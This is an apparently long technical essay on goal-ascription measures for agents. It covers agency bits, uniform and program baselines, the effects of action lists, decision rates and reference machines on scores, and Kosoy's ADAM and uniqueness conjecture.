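*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that the preference for simple functions weakens as networks have larger weights and more layers. Such networks become chaotic, meaning a tiny change in the input can completely change the output. In the fully chaotic limit, all functions are equally likely. The networks in the experiments were still some way from this limit, even with weights eight times the standard scale.

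Changing the weight scale therefore shifts the baseline between one that favours simplicity and a uniform one. Suppose a heater with seven on/off sensors is jammed on. Its policy ignores the sensors, so assume it is the most frequent function in the experiment above. The goal of always heating then has 6.5 agency bits with ordinary weights and 128 in the chaotic limit. If this goal takes 10 bits more to describe than the constant goal, the method ascribes no goal to the heater with ordinary weights and a strong desire for heat in the chaotic limit.

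The scale of the weights does not matter when a network has no hidden layer and always takes the action with the highest score, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which action that is. Oller and colleagues used this way of choosing actions for tasks with discrete actions, and found no need to tune the scale.

Other networks draw the action at random, using their outputs as probabilities. With small weights, every such network behaves almost like a coin flip, so the baseline approaches the single coin-flipping policy for which agency bits jump from zero to infinity. The choice between the two rules can also matter for trained networks. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) compares agents trained on computer-generated game levels to an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. In the game Miner, trained agents that drew their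 actions from the network's probabilities got 5.1 times the random return on new levels, but the same networks did worse than random when they always took the most likely action.

The random weights can also be centred on those of a trained model instead of on zero. *Neural Thickets* (2026) adds random noise to the weights of language models already trained on large amounts of text, and finds many variants that are better at particular tasks, especially in larger models. A follow-up, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), tried 300 random variants per model and found an improvement on school maths problems in 12 of 18 models. For those 12, doing better at maths than the original model takes at most about 8 agency bits when the baseline is centred on the trained weights. It would take vastly more with a baseline centred on zero, since a random network can hardly produce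 a sentence.

### Beyond counting

Counting soon takes too long, because each additional bit doubles the number of networks needed. The main runs by Oller and colleagues took almost 20 hours on a 32-core machine. Resolving 20 more bits the same way would take over 2,000 years.

Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics instead of plain counting. It changes a few weights at a time and increasingly penalizes returning to levels of accuracy it has often visited, so it spends as much time among rare networks as among common ones. The size of each level's penalty shows how rare that level is. With 600 training images, a run took between 304 and 645 hours on four or six graphics processors, and even then it compared only networks with at most five training errors. Measuring agency bits would require extending the search to the accuracy of ordinary random networks.

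Scherlis and Belrose (2025) describe a more direct method for the copy goal in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from the trained weights and measure how far these can move in various directions before the behaviour changes noticeably, then use the distances to estimate the size of the region in which networks behave alike. A few very wide directions account for most of the region. The simplest estimate uses directions chosen at random, which miss the wide ones, so it is too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improve it by favouring directions in which the behaviour changes slowly.

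They applied this to Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. The probability of drawing a network that behaves almost identically to it was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits.

Unlike the program baseline, the random-network baseline does not appear to keep the copy goal's score low. Storing 31 million weights at 16 bits each takes only about 0.5 billion bits, and a program for the copy goal needs little more than that. The random-network baseline assigns almost 39 bits to each weight, or about 1.2 billion bits in total, presumably because training moves many weights to values that are rare in the starting distribution. Taken at face value, these figures give the copy goal a score of about 0.7 billion bits.

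The true score is probably lower. The estimate leaves out networks that behave in the same way with very different weights, and the method tends to underestimate the size of the region it does cover. But a correction can only bring the copy goal back to about zero, not far below it. If a program of K(ξ) bits can compute the baseline, it can also assign every policy a code of about −log₂ ξ(π) bits, with shorter codes for likelier policies. The description of π is then at most K(ξ) bits longer than its code, apart from a constant, and

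score(copy) ≥ −K(ξ) − c.

This holds for every computable baseline, whether it draws networks, programs with a time limit or anything else.

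## How listing, splitting and timing actions changes the score

A uniform baseline gives every listed action the same probability, so someone has to choose which actions to list. The agent's behaviour rarely determines what the list should include. A step to the right can count as one action or several, and an action can last a second or a tenth of a second.

Suppose an agent goes left at a junction where it could go left or right, then up at another where it could go up or down. Under a uniform baseline over action sequences, "go left" and "go up" each score 1 agency bit. If we instead list seven kinds of step to the right, at slightly different angles but all leading to the same place, only one of the eight actions at the first junction goes left. "Go left" then scores 3 bits, while "go up" still scores 1. If "go left" takes one bit more to describe than "go up", its net score is 1 bit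 lower with the short list and 1 bit higher with the long one.

The gap grows as the agent repeats the trip. After ten trips, "always go left" and "always go up" both score 10 bits with the short list, but with the long list they score 30 and 10 bits respectively.

Splitting the action the agent takes has the opposite effect. If m listed actions serve a goal and n do not, the goal earns log₂((m + n)/m) bits when the agent takes one that serves it. With seven kinds of step to the left and one to the right, "go left" earns 0.19 bits. The copy goal earns 3 bits at that junction because it also specifies which kind of left step the agent took. If the agent picks the kind by some short rule, a longer list favours the copy goal.

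### Duplicate actions in practice

Lists with duplicates are common in software. The games in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* all have the same 15 actions, whether or not a game uses them. To find out how many differ, the study sampled 400 situations per game, tried every action from each, and compared what happened over the next five steps. The games had between 4 and 11 distinct effects. Miner has five. Its three leftward moves all have the same effect, as do its three rightward moves, and the other nine actions share the remaining three effects.

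Presumably one of those nine actions moves the agent up, one moves it down and seven do nothing. Under uniformly random actions, a step to the left then has a probability of 3/15 and scores 2.3 bits, while a step up has a probability of 1/15 and scores 3.9. Over 20 steps, a goal of digging upwards scores about 32 bits more than a goal of digging to the left, just because of how the designers laid out the controls.

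Duplicates can also change which policy we take the agent to have. A trained network may split its preference for going left among three equivalent actions, so that the single most probable action has an effect the network favours less. In the study, adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the top one changed the chosen effect on 38 per cent of steps in Miner and 73 per cent in a game called Heist, but the agents did not play better.

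Storing actions in a computer can create duplicates too. Two bits have four possible values, so encoding three actions leaves one value spare. If the software treats the spare value as a second code for the first action, random bits produce that action half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Over ten steps, an agent that always takes the first action scores 10 agency bits, and one that always takes the second scores 20. If the baseline chose uniformly among the three actions instead, both agents would score 15.8 bits.

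Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism includes an encoding of this kind. The agent's programs output a fixed number of symbols, which a decoding map turns into an action. The definition does not require every action to have the same number of codes. Their baseline is a distribution over policies, which already consist of decoded actions, so the map alone does not distort the score. It can do so if someone builds the baseline by drawing random symbols. Longer codes reduce the imbalance but do not remove it. With eight bits, the three actions get 86, 85 and 85 codes, a difference of 0.017 bits per step, which adds up to 17 bits after 1,000 steps.

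### How people treat similar options

Roboticists met the same problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from their movements. They often use the *Boltzmann model*, which assumes that a person chooses a path with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, as in the route model for taxi drivers. If there are two equally good paths, one on each side of an obstacle, the model gives the left path a probability of one half. Adding two more paths on the right that barely differ from the existing right path lowers the left path's probability to a quarter.

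Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people behave like this. They recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed an attention check, and asked the rest to pick a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Given this figure, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23 per cent will go left when there is one good path on the left and three on the right, but 41 per cent of the 37 people who saw that version went left.

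Their own model, LESS, divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths are available:

Pr[path] ∝ e^(reward of the path) / (total similarity to all available paths).

The three paths on the right then count as roughly one, and the prediction stays at 47.5 per cent. The observed 41 per cent differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from 47.5 per cent. With 37 people, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the study is good evidence that people don't count every path in full, but the sample is too small to show that they ignore the extra paths entirely.

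Similar options also distort what an observer infers. If a person demonstrates a path that has many near-copies, an observer using the Boltzmann model infers too little from it, because so many alternatives look equally good. If the path has few similar alternatives, the observer infers too much. LESS reduces both errors if people group similar paths. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference worked better with the model that had generated the data.

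Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. An observer cannot consider every path an arm could take, so the researchers sampled the alternatives at random. In a task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS reached more consistent conclusions across samples than the Boltzmann model when it learned from a single demonstration and had at most 100 alternatives. The Boltzmann model was more consistent when the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations.

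Someone has to choose the features that LESS uses to measure how similar paths are. Like the taxi data, the user study provides little evidence about what purposeless behaviour would look like.

### Merging duplicates

Merging actions that have the same effect is an obvious repair. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that explore by keeping their actions as random as possible. Such agents spend too much time in states that several actions lead to. In one test, the agent starts at the bottom right of a grid of four rooms, the goal is at the top left, and the list of actions contains many copies of "Right".

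They replace the usual measure of an action's surprise, −log π(a), with

−log(π(a) + η(a)),

where η(a) is the total probability of the other actions that lead to the same next state. In the example with seven steps to the right, a uniform choice gives each of them a surprise of 3 bits on its own, but only 0.19 bits once the other six count as well. Keeping this measure high is equivalent to merging the duplicates and then keeping the choice among the merged actions random. "Go left" is back to 1 bit.

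In a deterministic environment, two actions are duplicates in a given state if they lead to the same next state. Baram and colleagues therefore train a network to guess the action from the states before and after it, which is easier than predicting what every action will do.

Later methods differ mainly in how they recognise duplicates. *No Prior Mask* (2023) groups actions whose effects on the state are similar enough and blocks all but one in each group. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates each action's causal effect on the next state and suppresses redundant actions.

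Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Entropy*, found this problem when training a model to repair simulations of an organism's metabolism by adding and deleting chemical reactions. Many different sets of edits amount to the same repair, so rewarding variety among raw edits with weight β gives a repair with n equivalent versions an unearned advantage of β · log n. They therefore reduced each set of edits to its essential core before measuring variety. Trained this way, the model solved 20.1 per cent of 2,212 new cases, with 32 attempts at each. It solved 17.9 per cent when trained without a reward for variety and 17.1 per cent when rewarded for variety among raw edits, though the difference between these last two is within the variation between runs.

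So merging seems to help agents that explore, but using it to define a baseline can remove exactly what agency bits are supposed to measure. Suppose that entering a code into the safe with the patternless 20-bit code is a single action. About a million wrong codes do nothing. Merging them leaves two actions, so opening the safe scores 1 agency bit instead of 20. The wrong codes are duplicates when judged by their effects, just as the seven steps to the right are.

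We could merge only those actions that have the same effect in every possible world. The codes would still count as separate actions, since each would open some other safe. But somebody would have to decide which worlds are possible, and in some of them the angle of a step to the right probably matters too.

### Decisions per second

Suppose a robot goes through the left one of two doors and then moves forward for 60 seconds, when it could have stood still at any time. If it makes one decision a second, a uniform baseline over action sequences gives 60 agency bits for "keep moving". At ten decisions a second, it gives 600. "Take the left door" gets 1 bit in both cases. If "keep moving" takes 80 more bits to describe, it scores 21 bits lower than "take the left door" at the slower rate and 519 bits higher at the faster one, although the robot does the same thing. Finer timing therefore favours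 goals that take sustained effort over goals that depend on a single choice.

An agent can score highly without pursuing a goal very consistently. A robot that moves at one metre a second but stands still 40 per cent of the time covers 36 metres in a minute. For the goal of covering as much distance as possible, it scores 3.7 bits at one decision a second, 21 at ten and about 180 at a hundred. The score rises because a random robot averages 30 metres and strays less from that average the more often it decides.

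(With a uniform baseline over complete policies, the numbers rise much faster. The ten-step thermostat's 2,046 agency bits would become over two million if it took twenty independent readings in the same time.)

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove a general version of this averaging. They consider an agent in a smoothly changing world that follows a fixed policy but, at each step, takes a random action with some probability. As the steps get shorter, its path converges to a deterministic one in which each action contributes in proportion to its probability. If the agent always acts at random, this is the path that the average action would produce. In the limit, the baseline becomes the single coin-flipping policy, so every random robot covers exactly 30 metres and a robot that covers 31 has infinitely many agency bits.

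Q-learning, a standard learning method, estimates how good each action is in each state. When an action lasts only an instant, choosing the wrong one hardly matters, so the estimates for all actions in a state converge to the same number and no longer show which action is best. Tallec and colleagues changed the method to learn the differences between actions separately, scaled by the length of a step. Their version was fairly robust to step length on three of five simulated control tasks. Of the remaining two, one had results dominated by noise, and one still seemed to depend on step length.

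They also changed the random exploration to use noise that drifts, so that its value at one moment is close to its value a moment before, instead of drawing fresh noise at every step. This noise still produces varied behaviour when the steps become very short. This part of their method also applies to baselines.

The simplest version for the robot is a baseline that chooses at random between moving and standing still once a second on average, and otherwise repeats its last action. At ten decisions a second, a moving robot keeps moving at the next decision with probability 0.95. The probability that it moves for the whole minute is therefore ½ · 0.95^599, which gives 45 bits.

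| Decisions per second | Left door | Keep moving, fresh draw each time | Keep moving, redraw once a second on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 1 | 600 | 45.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 6,000 | 44.4 |

The figures in the last column approach 44.3 as the steps get shorter, so the decision rate hardly matters. But someone still has to choose how long random behaviour persists. If the baseline redraws its choice once every ten seconds on average, "keep moving" scores only about 5.3 bits. Random neural networks also tend to persist in an action, for a time that depends on the network and on how quickly the observations change.

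### Speeds and other continuous actions

Continuous actions, such as choosing a speed, can't be listed, so a uniform baseline has to be defined on a scale. A distribution that is uniform on one scale is usually not uniform on another. Bertrand's paradox about random chords of a circle is the best-known example.

Suppose a cyclist can ride at any speed from 1 to 100 kilometres an hour and chooses 30. Whether "go slowly" or "go fast" scores higher as the cyclist's goal depends on the scale used for the random baseline. If speed is uniform, 29/99 of the probability lies at or below 30, so "go slowly" scores 1.77 bits and "go fast" scores 0.50. If the logarithm of speed is uniform, every doubling of speed is equally likely and about 74 per cent of the probability lies at or below 30, so "go slowly" scores 0.44 bits and "go fast" scores 1.94. A baseline uniform in pace, the time per kilometre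 that runners often use, gives a third result.

| Uniform over | Go slowly | Go fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.77 | 0.50 |
| Logarithm of speed | 0.44 | 1.94 |
| Time per kilometre | 0.03 | 5.41 |

If the two goals have equally long descriptions, the cyclist wants to go slowly on the first scale and fast on the other two.

Rounding makes the list finite again, but the result depends on how finely we round. With whole kilometres an hour there are 100 options, and "ride at exactly 30" scores 6.6 bits. It scores 10 bits with steps of a tenth and 13.3 with steps of a hundredth, while "go slowly" stays at around 1.8. A finer scale favours goals that require an exact value, much as finer timing favours goals that require sustained effort.

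Statisticians face the same problem when they choose prior probabilities. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses the example of raven colour. If we record only whether each raven is black, a uniform prior treats all proportions of black ravens as equally likely, and the expected proportion is one half. If we record black, white or coloured instead, a uniform prior over the three proportions makes high proportions of black less likely, and the expected proportion drops to a third, even though we have learned nothing new about ravens.

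Trying to avoid this within the usual family of priors makes matters worse. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) remarks that a prior that gives consistent results under every regrouping is unacceptably overconfident. In the raven example, such a prior assigns probability 1 to the next raven being black after just one black raven has been observed.

Under a uniform distribution over a finite list, splitting one option into several or merging several into one changes the probabilities. Merely renaming options, such as by swapping the names "left" and "right", leaves each option's probability the same.

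### What the program baseline guarantees

The program baseline depends much less on how we list actions, as a short derivation shows. Suppose a program of t bits translates policies from an old list of actions to a new one without changing what they bring about. Putting this translator in front of any program for an old policy gives a program for the corresponding new one. A random program begins with the translator with probability 2^(−t), so for every goal

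Pr_new[EU(π′) ≥ EU(π)] ≥ 2^(−t − c) · Pr_old[EU(π′) ≥ EU(π)],

where c is a constant that covers details of the encoding. The goal therefore gains at most t + c agency bits from the new list. If another translator, of t′ bits, converts policies back, the goal loses at most t′ + c. Changing the list thus changes the number of agency bits by at most the length of the longer translator, plus a constant.

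Hutter proves a closely related result for prior probabilities that halve with each extra bit of description length. Changing the scale or regrouping the options changes these probabilities by at most a constant factor if a short program can make the change.

For the junction with seven kinds of step to the right, both translators are short. One replaces "right" with the first of the seven kinds, and the other replaces all seven kinds with "right". If each takes 10 bits, the longer list can change the agency bits for "always go left" by at most 10 + c, however many times the agent makes the trip. With a uniform baseline over action sequences, the change is 2 bits per trip, or 2,000 bits after a thousand trips.

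To translate from one decision a second to ten, a program only has to repeat every decision ten times. It has to contain the number 10, so its length grows roughly with the logarithm of the rate, and "keep moving" cannot go from 60 bits to 600. Ten decisions a second cannot be translated exactly into one, because a robot that decides ten times a second can stop and start again within one second. For goals that depend on such details, the guarantee holds only when translating from the slower rate to the faster one.

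A new list can also change the description length of a goal that mentions actions, again by at most the length of a translator. In the worst case, one goal's lead over another can therefore change by about 2(t + t′) bits plus a constant, or by about t + t′ bits if the goals mention only results, such as an open safe. A new list can eliminate a lead only if the lead is no larger than this limit.

For example, a 20-bit code is about six decimal digits long. "Open the safe" had 24 agency bits and a 12-bit description, so it scored 12. Suppose the six digits are all different, and somebody relabels the keypad so that the code becomes 1-2-3-4-5-6. The agent still presses the same physical keys, but if a 7-bit program can press the keys in numerical order, the goal has at most about 7 agency bits and its score drops to about −5 or less. The constant goal, which scores slightly below zero, may now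 rank higher.

This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the relabelling itself contains the code. Picking six different keys in a particular order takes 17.2 bits, and the goal's score fell by about 17. With a patternless 60-digit code, the same goal would score about 190. Describing one of the 10! ways to relabel ten keys takes at most 22 bits, so no relabelling could remove more than a small part of that score.

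In simple environments, where no goal can score much above zero under the program baseline, the leading goals are often only a few bits apart, so a translator of 10 or 20 bits could reorder them. Under this baseline, the effect of a new list doesn't grow with the length of the run, but it could still change which goal comes first.

### Where a person's outputs begin

People, unlike robots, have no design specification that says which signals count as actions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether a person's outputs are muscle contractions, the electrical potentials of neurons at the boundary of the brain, or those at the boundary of the cortex. It also asks whether an inner monologue counts as input and output.

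Under a uniform baseline, describing outputs as muscle movements rather than decisions affects the score in much the same way as changing the decision rate. Suppose that a person's outputs are their muscle settings, chosen ten times a second, and that one combination in a thousand keeps them upright at any moment. Standing for a minute then scores about 6,000 agency bits. Accepting a job offer by saying "yes" might score a hundred, since random contractions rarely produce a word. If the outputs are instead decisions to sit or stand and to accept or refuse, each goal scores one bit. The muscle-level scores would imply that the person cares far more about posture than about work, unless the description lengths compensated.

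The program baseline helps less here than with a keypad. To translate signals at the edge of the brain into muscle contractions, a program has to describe how the nerves and muscles in between respond. Nobody knows how long such a program would be, but it is surely much longer than 20 bits. A lead is secure only if it is larger than the program's length.

Even with an agreed boundary, someone has to direct the AI to it. If sensors on a person's muscles send signals to the AI, it may treat the sensor readings, rather than the muscle contractions, as the person's outputs. Kosoy proposes using the theory to find the boundary. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is supposed to determine which computations the universe is running, and ADAM which of these are agents. Together they would form an *agent detector*, a mathematical operation that takes a hypothesis about the universe and returns the agents in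 it. Since an agent in this framework is a program, the detector would also specify what the person would do in situations that never arise.

An agent detector with a uniform baseline would tend to select the most finely divided outputs available, because more choices mean more agency bits. ADAM avoids this because it cannot exceed the policy's description length by more than a constant. Splitting a movement into a thousand smaller ones adds almost nothing to that length if a short rule connects them.

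Kosoy does not know how this would work for people and hopes to combine the theory with brain science once it is more mature. She suspects that a version of ADAM for agents that can reason about their own computations would count some of a person's mental life as input and output. A list of that person's actions would then have to include some of their thoughts.

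## How the reference machine enters the score

Under the program baseline, a new list of actions changes a goal's agency bits by at most about the length of a program that translates between the lists. A similar argument limits how much the programming language matters. The reference machine is the computer that runs this language. It is universal, meaning that it can run any other machine's programs once it has suitable instructions. Many machines are universal, and an agent's behaviour does not determine which one to use as the reference.

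Take two such machines. Let t₁ be the length of the shortest translator that lets machine 1 run machine 2's programs, and t₂ the length of the shortest one in the other direction. Then for every goal U

K₁(U) ≤ K₂(U) + t₁ and K₂(U) ≤ K₁(U) + t₂.

By the *invariance theorem*, changing the reference machine changes the length of a goal's shortest program by at most a constant, which is the same for every goal. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) proves this in two steps. Putting a translator in front of the shortest program for a goal U on machine 2 gives a program for U on machine 1. The shortest program for U on machine 1 therefore cannot be longer than this one. The same translator works for every goal, so its length serves as the constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where a single number bounds the difference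 for every string.

The theorem requires machines that can run a translator followed by an otherwise unchanged program. The same lecture notes describe a universal machine that accepts its input only as a row of ones. It can compute anything computable, but a 20-bit program might take a million ones to write, and no constant bounds the increase in length across all programs.

*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) refers to "the" Kolmogorov complexity without naming a machine, as is common. This is harmless in proofs that only need a constant to exist, but a ranking of goals also depends on the constant's size.

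### How large a lead has to be

Suppose the baseline is uniform, so that the machine affects only K(U). In the worst case, changing from machine 1 to machine 2 lengthens the leading goal's description by t₂ bits and shortens a rival's by t₁. The change can therefore reverse their ranking only if the lead is less than t₁ + t₂ bits.

The robot that skips every tenth of thirty lamps is an example of a reversal. In the first language, "except every tenth" takes 6 bits. A second language with no command for regular intervals could need 15 bits for the same phrase.

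| Goal | Agency bits | Score, first language | Score, second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lamps | 17.9 | 17.9 − 4 = 13.9 | 17.9 − 4 = 13.9 |
| Copy goal | 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 − 19 = 11 |

In the first language, the method ascribes to the robot the goal of having every tenth lamp off. In the second, it ascribes the goal of having as many lamps on as possible, which the robot falls a little short of.

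If the two translators take 10 and 40 bits, the theorem does not rule out a change of language reversing a lead of 6 bits. With 130 lamps, the copy goal leads by about 52 bits in the first language, more than the translators' combined 50 bits, so changing to the second cannot reverse the order. Under a uniform baseline over action sequences, such leads often grow with every action while the translators stay the same length. For an agent whose errors follow a rule, the choice of machine eventually stops affecting which goal scores highest, but the copy goal then scores highest on every machine.

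Under the program baseline, most of these large leads disappear, and in simple environments the remaining ones are about as large as the constants in the theorem. The program baseline gives more sensible goals, but its results depend more on the choice of reference machine.

The practical size of these constants is partly guesswork. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote a 1965 remark by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. He doubted that anyone could choose a language in a non-arbitrary way, but expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. A few hundred bits are very little next to a novel, but a difference of 100 bits between two rival goals amounts to odds of about 10³⁰ to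 one in the probability form of the score.

### A one-bit description for any goal

Not all machines are reasonable choices for the reference machine. Müller starts with an ordinary machine and a string of a million coin flips, which the machine would produce from a random program with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a second machine that outputs this string when given the program 0. If a program begins with 1, the second machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, but it produces the string with a probability of more than one half.

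The string could also encode a goal. The chosen goal then has a one-bit description, and every other description becomes one bit longer. This may not be enough to put the goal first, because it still needs agency bits, but we can also require every other program to begin with 31 ones instead of a single one.

Suppose the baseline is uniform, the robot lights 27 of the 30 lamps, and the chosen goal is to keep the lamps *off*. Nearly all random sequences serve this goal at least as well as the robot does, so the goal has almost no agency bits and scores about −1. Every other goal has at most 30 agency bits and a description of at least 32 bits, so it scores −2 or less. The method therefore ascribes the chosen goal to the robot, even though the robot lit most of the lamps. With enough ones, the same construction can make the method ascribe any goal to any agent that acts a finite number of times.

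This is compatible with the invariance theorem, which implies that if two machines are fixed in advance, a goal with a large enough lead on one also leads on the other. Someone who chooses the machine after the agent's behaviour is fixed can still get any result they like.

### When one machine sets both terms

Under the program baseline, the machine also determines how likely each random policy is. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that shifting description length by a constant multiplies probability by a constant factor. As with a new list of actions, the translators limit the effect. Agency bits rise by at most t₂ and fall by at most t₁, plus a small constant. If the changes in agency bits and description length add together, a goal's score changes by t₁ + t₂ bits, and its lead over another goal changes by twice that.

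The reference machine's effects on goal descriptions and on policy programs often partly cancel. Suppose a machine requires 31 ones before every program. Each goal's description grows by 31 bits. The programs for policies also grow by 31 bits, but their relative probabilities stay the same, so every goal loses 31 points and the ranking does not change. If we count the length of the shortest program that does as well as the agent, as ADAM does, that length and the goal's description length both grow by 31 bits, so the score stays the same too.

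A new command is more selective, because it shortens only the programs that use it. In the example of the agent at the safe, "open the safe" took 12 bits to describe, and a program that opens it needed 24 bits, including the 20-bit code. "Solve the puzzle" took 18 bits, and with free computation a program that solves it by searching needed 22. Adding a three-bit command for one item at a time illustrates three possible effects, ignoring the fraction of a bit or so by which this lengthens other commands.

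| New command for | Goal | Agency bits | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | Solve the puzzle | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| the puzzle | Solve the puzzle | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| nothing | Open the safe | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| the code | Open the safe | 7 | 12 | −5 |
| "open the safe" | Open the safe | 24 | 3 | 21 |

The puzzle appears both in the goal and in the program that achieves it, so shortening its description changes neither goal's rank. The safe's code appears only in the program, so giving the reference machine a command for the code makes success less remarkable without making the goal simpler. A command for "open the safe" makes the goal simpler but leaves success just as remarkable, since a random program would still contain the right code only by chance.

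Müller's one-bit string belongs with that last case. The machine outputs the string and stops, so longer programs cannot use the short command as a component, and nothing offsets the goal's gain.

### Beliefs have no such bound

The machine enters the score in a third place if the environment model ζ is a Solomonoff prior, because that prior measures simplicity relative to a machine. Changing the machine changes the weight of each hypothesis by at most a constant factor. But a small change in the weights can change which of two policies has the higher expected utility, and no constant limits how far a policy can move in the ranking.

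Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on the machine in just this way. It averages a policy's performance over all computable environments ν:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν(π),

where w_ν is the prior weight of the environment, larger for simpler ones, and V_ν(π) is the policy's expected reward in it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with later rewards discounted. AIXI scores highest if it uses the same prior as the measure.

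Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that this score is entirely relative to the machine. One of their constructions can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as "always press left". It uses an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts until the agent does anything other than press left, and then gives no further reward. One can then build a machine whose prior gives this environment 1,024 times as much weight as the ordinary prior does.

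While the agent presses left, the environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so experience never changes their relative weights. The agent believes that pressing anything else leads to permanent zero reward with probability 1,024/1,025, so its expected reward from doing so is at most 1/1,025. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left as long as it expects at least about a thousandth of the maximum reward from it, and never learns that its belief about the other actions is false.

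On the ordinary machine, an AIXI with a suitably chosen prior of this kind scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence. Any computable policy scores arbitrarily close to the highest on some machine, and Leike and Hutter point out that this includes doing nothing. They also give a simpler example of an environment in which the agent's first action leads to full reward for ever or to none. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, every policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

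*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with prediction. The number of errors Solomonoff's method makes on a computable binary sequence is at most the sequence's description length, so changing the reference machine adds at most a constant number. Unlike a predictor, which sees the correct answer after every guess, an agent sees only the results of its own actions.

The goal score has the same problem. Suppose an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, "get reward" takes 30, and ζ is a prior under which any departure from this policy probably leads to low reward. If the policy's expected future reward never falls too low, only policies that behave identically do as well. "Get reward" then has about 1,000 agency bits under the program baseline and scores about 970. In effect this is the copy goal again, but the requirement of an exact match is now in the beliefs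 instead of the utility function, so its length is not subtracted from the score.

Another of Leike and Hutter's machines has the opposite effect. For an agent that lives for m steps and has two actions, the first m bits of each program determine which of the agent's actions the machine flips. Since these bits are random, every policy has the same expected reward, and "get reward" has no agency bits.

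ADAM prevents the first kind of manipulation by penalizing the description length of the machine that defines the prior. A description of the threatening machine has to include the policy, so K(U, M) is about 1,000 bits and the score falls back to around zero.

The penalty that Kosoy's 2020 formula places on beliefs would apparently be too small to prevent this manipulation. The threatening prior still gives the ordinary prior a weight of 1/1,025, so the divergence is at most about 10 bits, however complex the policy is.

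Requiring short translators would not exclude such machines. Two machines can have short translators in both directions and still lead to completely different judgments about which policy is intelligent. In Leike and Hutter's constructions, the threatening machine needs only 10 bits to run ordinary programs. In the other direction, the translator has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and the number 1,024, which doesn't take many bits for a policy like "always press left".

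### Where Kosoy expects a stable answer

ADAM searches over all goals and all machines M, so changing the reference machine M₀ changes only the candidates' description lengths. The measure therefore changes by at most a constant. The highest score is also stable under changes to the machine that measures description length if ζ is held fixed, but it is not stable under changes to the machine that defines ζ.

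The highest score can stay stable while the goal that earns it changes. Kosoy hopes for a stable goal only when a policy is highly agentic, and the gaps between scores suggest why. For a rock or a jammed heater, all the leading goals score within a few bits of zero, so almost any new command can reorder them. If a policy's best goal scores 1,000 bits, the constant goal and the copy goal are about 1,000 bits behind, and switching between machines with translators of 100 or 200 bits cannot rank them first. But if two serious candidates both score close to 1,000 bits, the choice of machine can still determine which ranks first.

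One commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* doubted that capable programs would score so highly. The commenter's example was a program that approximates AIXI by explicit search, with an effort level set by the Ackermann function, which is astronomically large even for a small input k. The program consists of a search routine of C bits, a description of the goal and about log k bits for the effort. By the commenter's rough argument, its agency is at most about 2C + log k. Like the length of a translator, C depends on the reference machine, so changing the machine might matter even for such a powerful optimiser. Kosoy agreed that the point is important and regards ADAM without computation costs as a toy model.

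### The uniqueness conjecture

Kosoy's conjecture about ideal agents concerns a policy with infinite agency that is AIXI for some computable utility function. If the policy is AIXI for both U₁ and U₂, the two should be *locally equivalent*. This means that for every infinite history there are numbers α > 0 and β such that

U₁ = α · U₂ + β

for all histories that share a long enough beginning with it. Multiplying utilities by a positive number or adding a constant never changes a choice, so nobody could hope to recover more than this.

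The first of two doubts Frank_R raised in *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies* was that squaring a utility function between 0 and 1 leaves its maximum in the same place. Kosoy replied that squaring changes expected values. For instance, a sure utility of 0.5 is better than an even chance of 0.8 or 0.1, which averages 0.45. After squaring, the gamble is better, because it averages 0.325 and the sure option is worth 0.25.

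The second doubt was about situations the agent avoids. If a Go program assigned some strange board position −1.01 instead of −1, its winning strategy would presumably stay the same. This doubt led Kosoy to the counterexample in which U₂ equals U₁ except that it is 0 after an action the policy never takes. After that action, U₂ is constant while U₁ may vary, so no α and β can relate them.

She suggested four repairs:

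- Let utility depend only on observations and not on actions.
- Use *instrumental* reward functions, which depend on how the environment would respond from then on.
- Compare the utility functions only on histories that the policy can produce.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would not take.

Kosoy saw a difficulty with each of the last two. An AI that pursues a person's goals better than the person does will reach histories that the person's policy doesn't produce, so agreement on the histories it does produce may not be enough. It is also unclear how to extend optimality after untaken actions to agents with finite agency.

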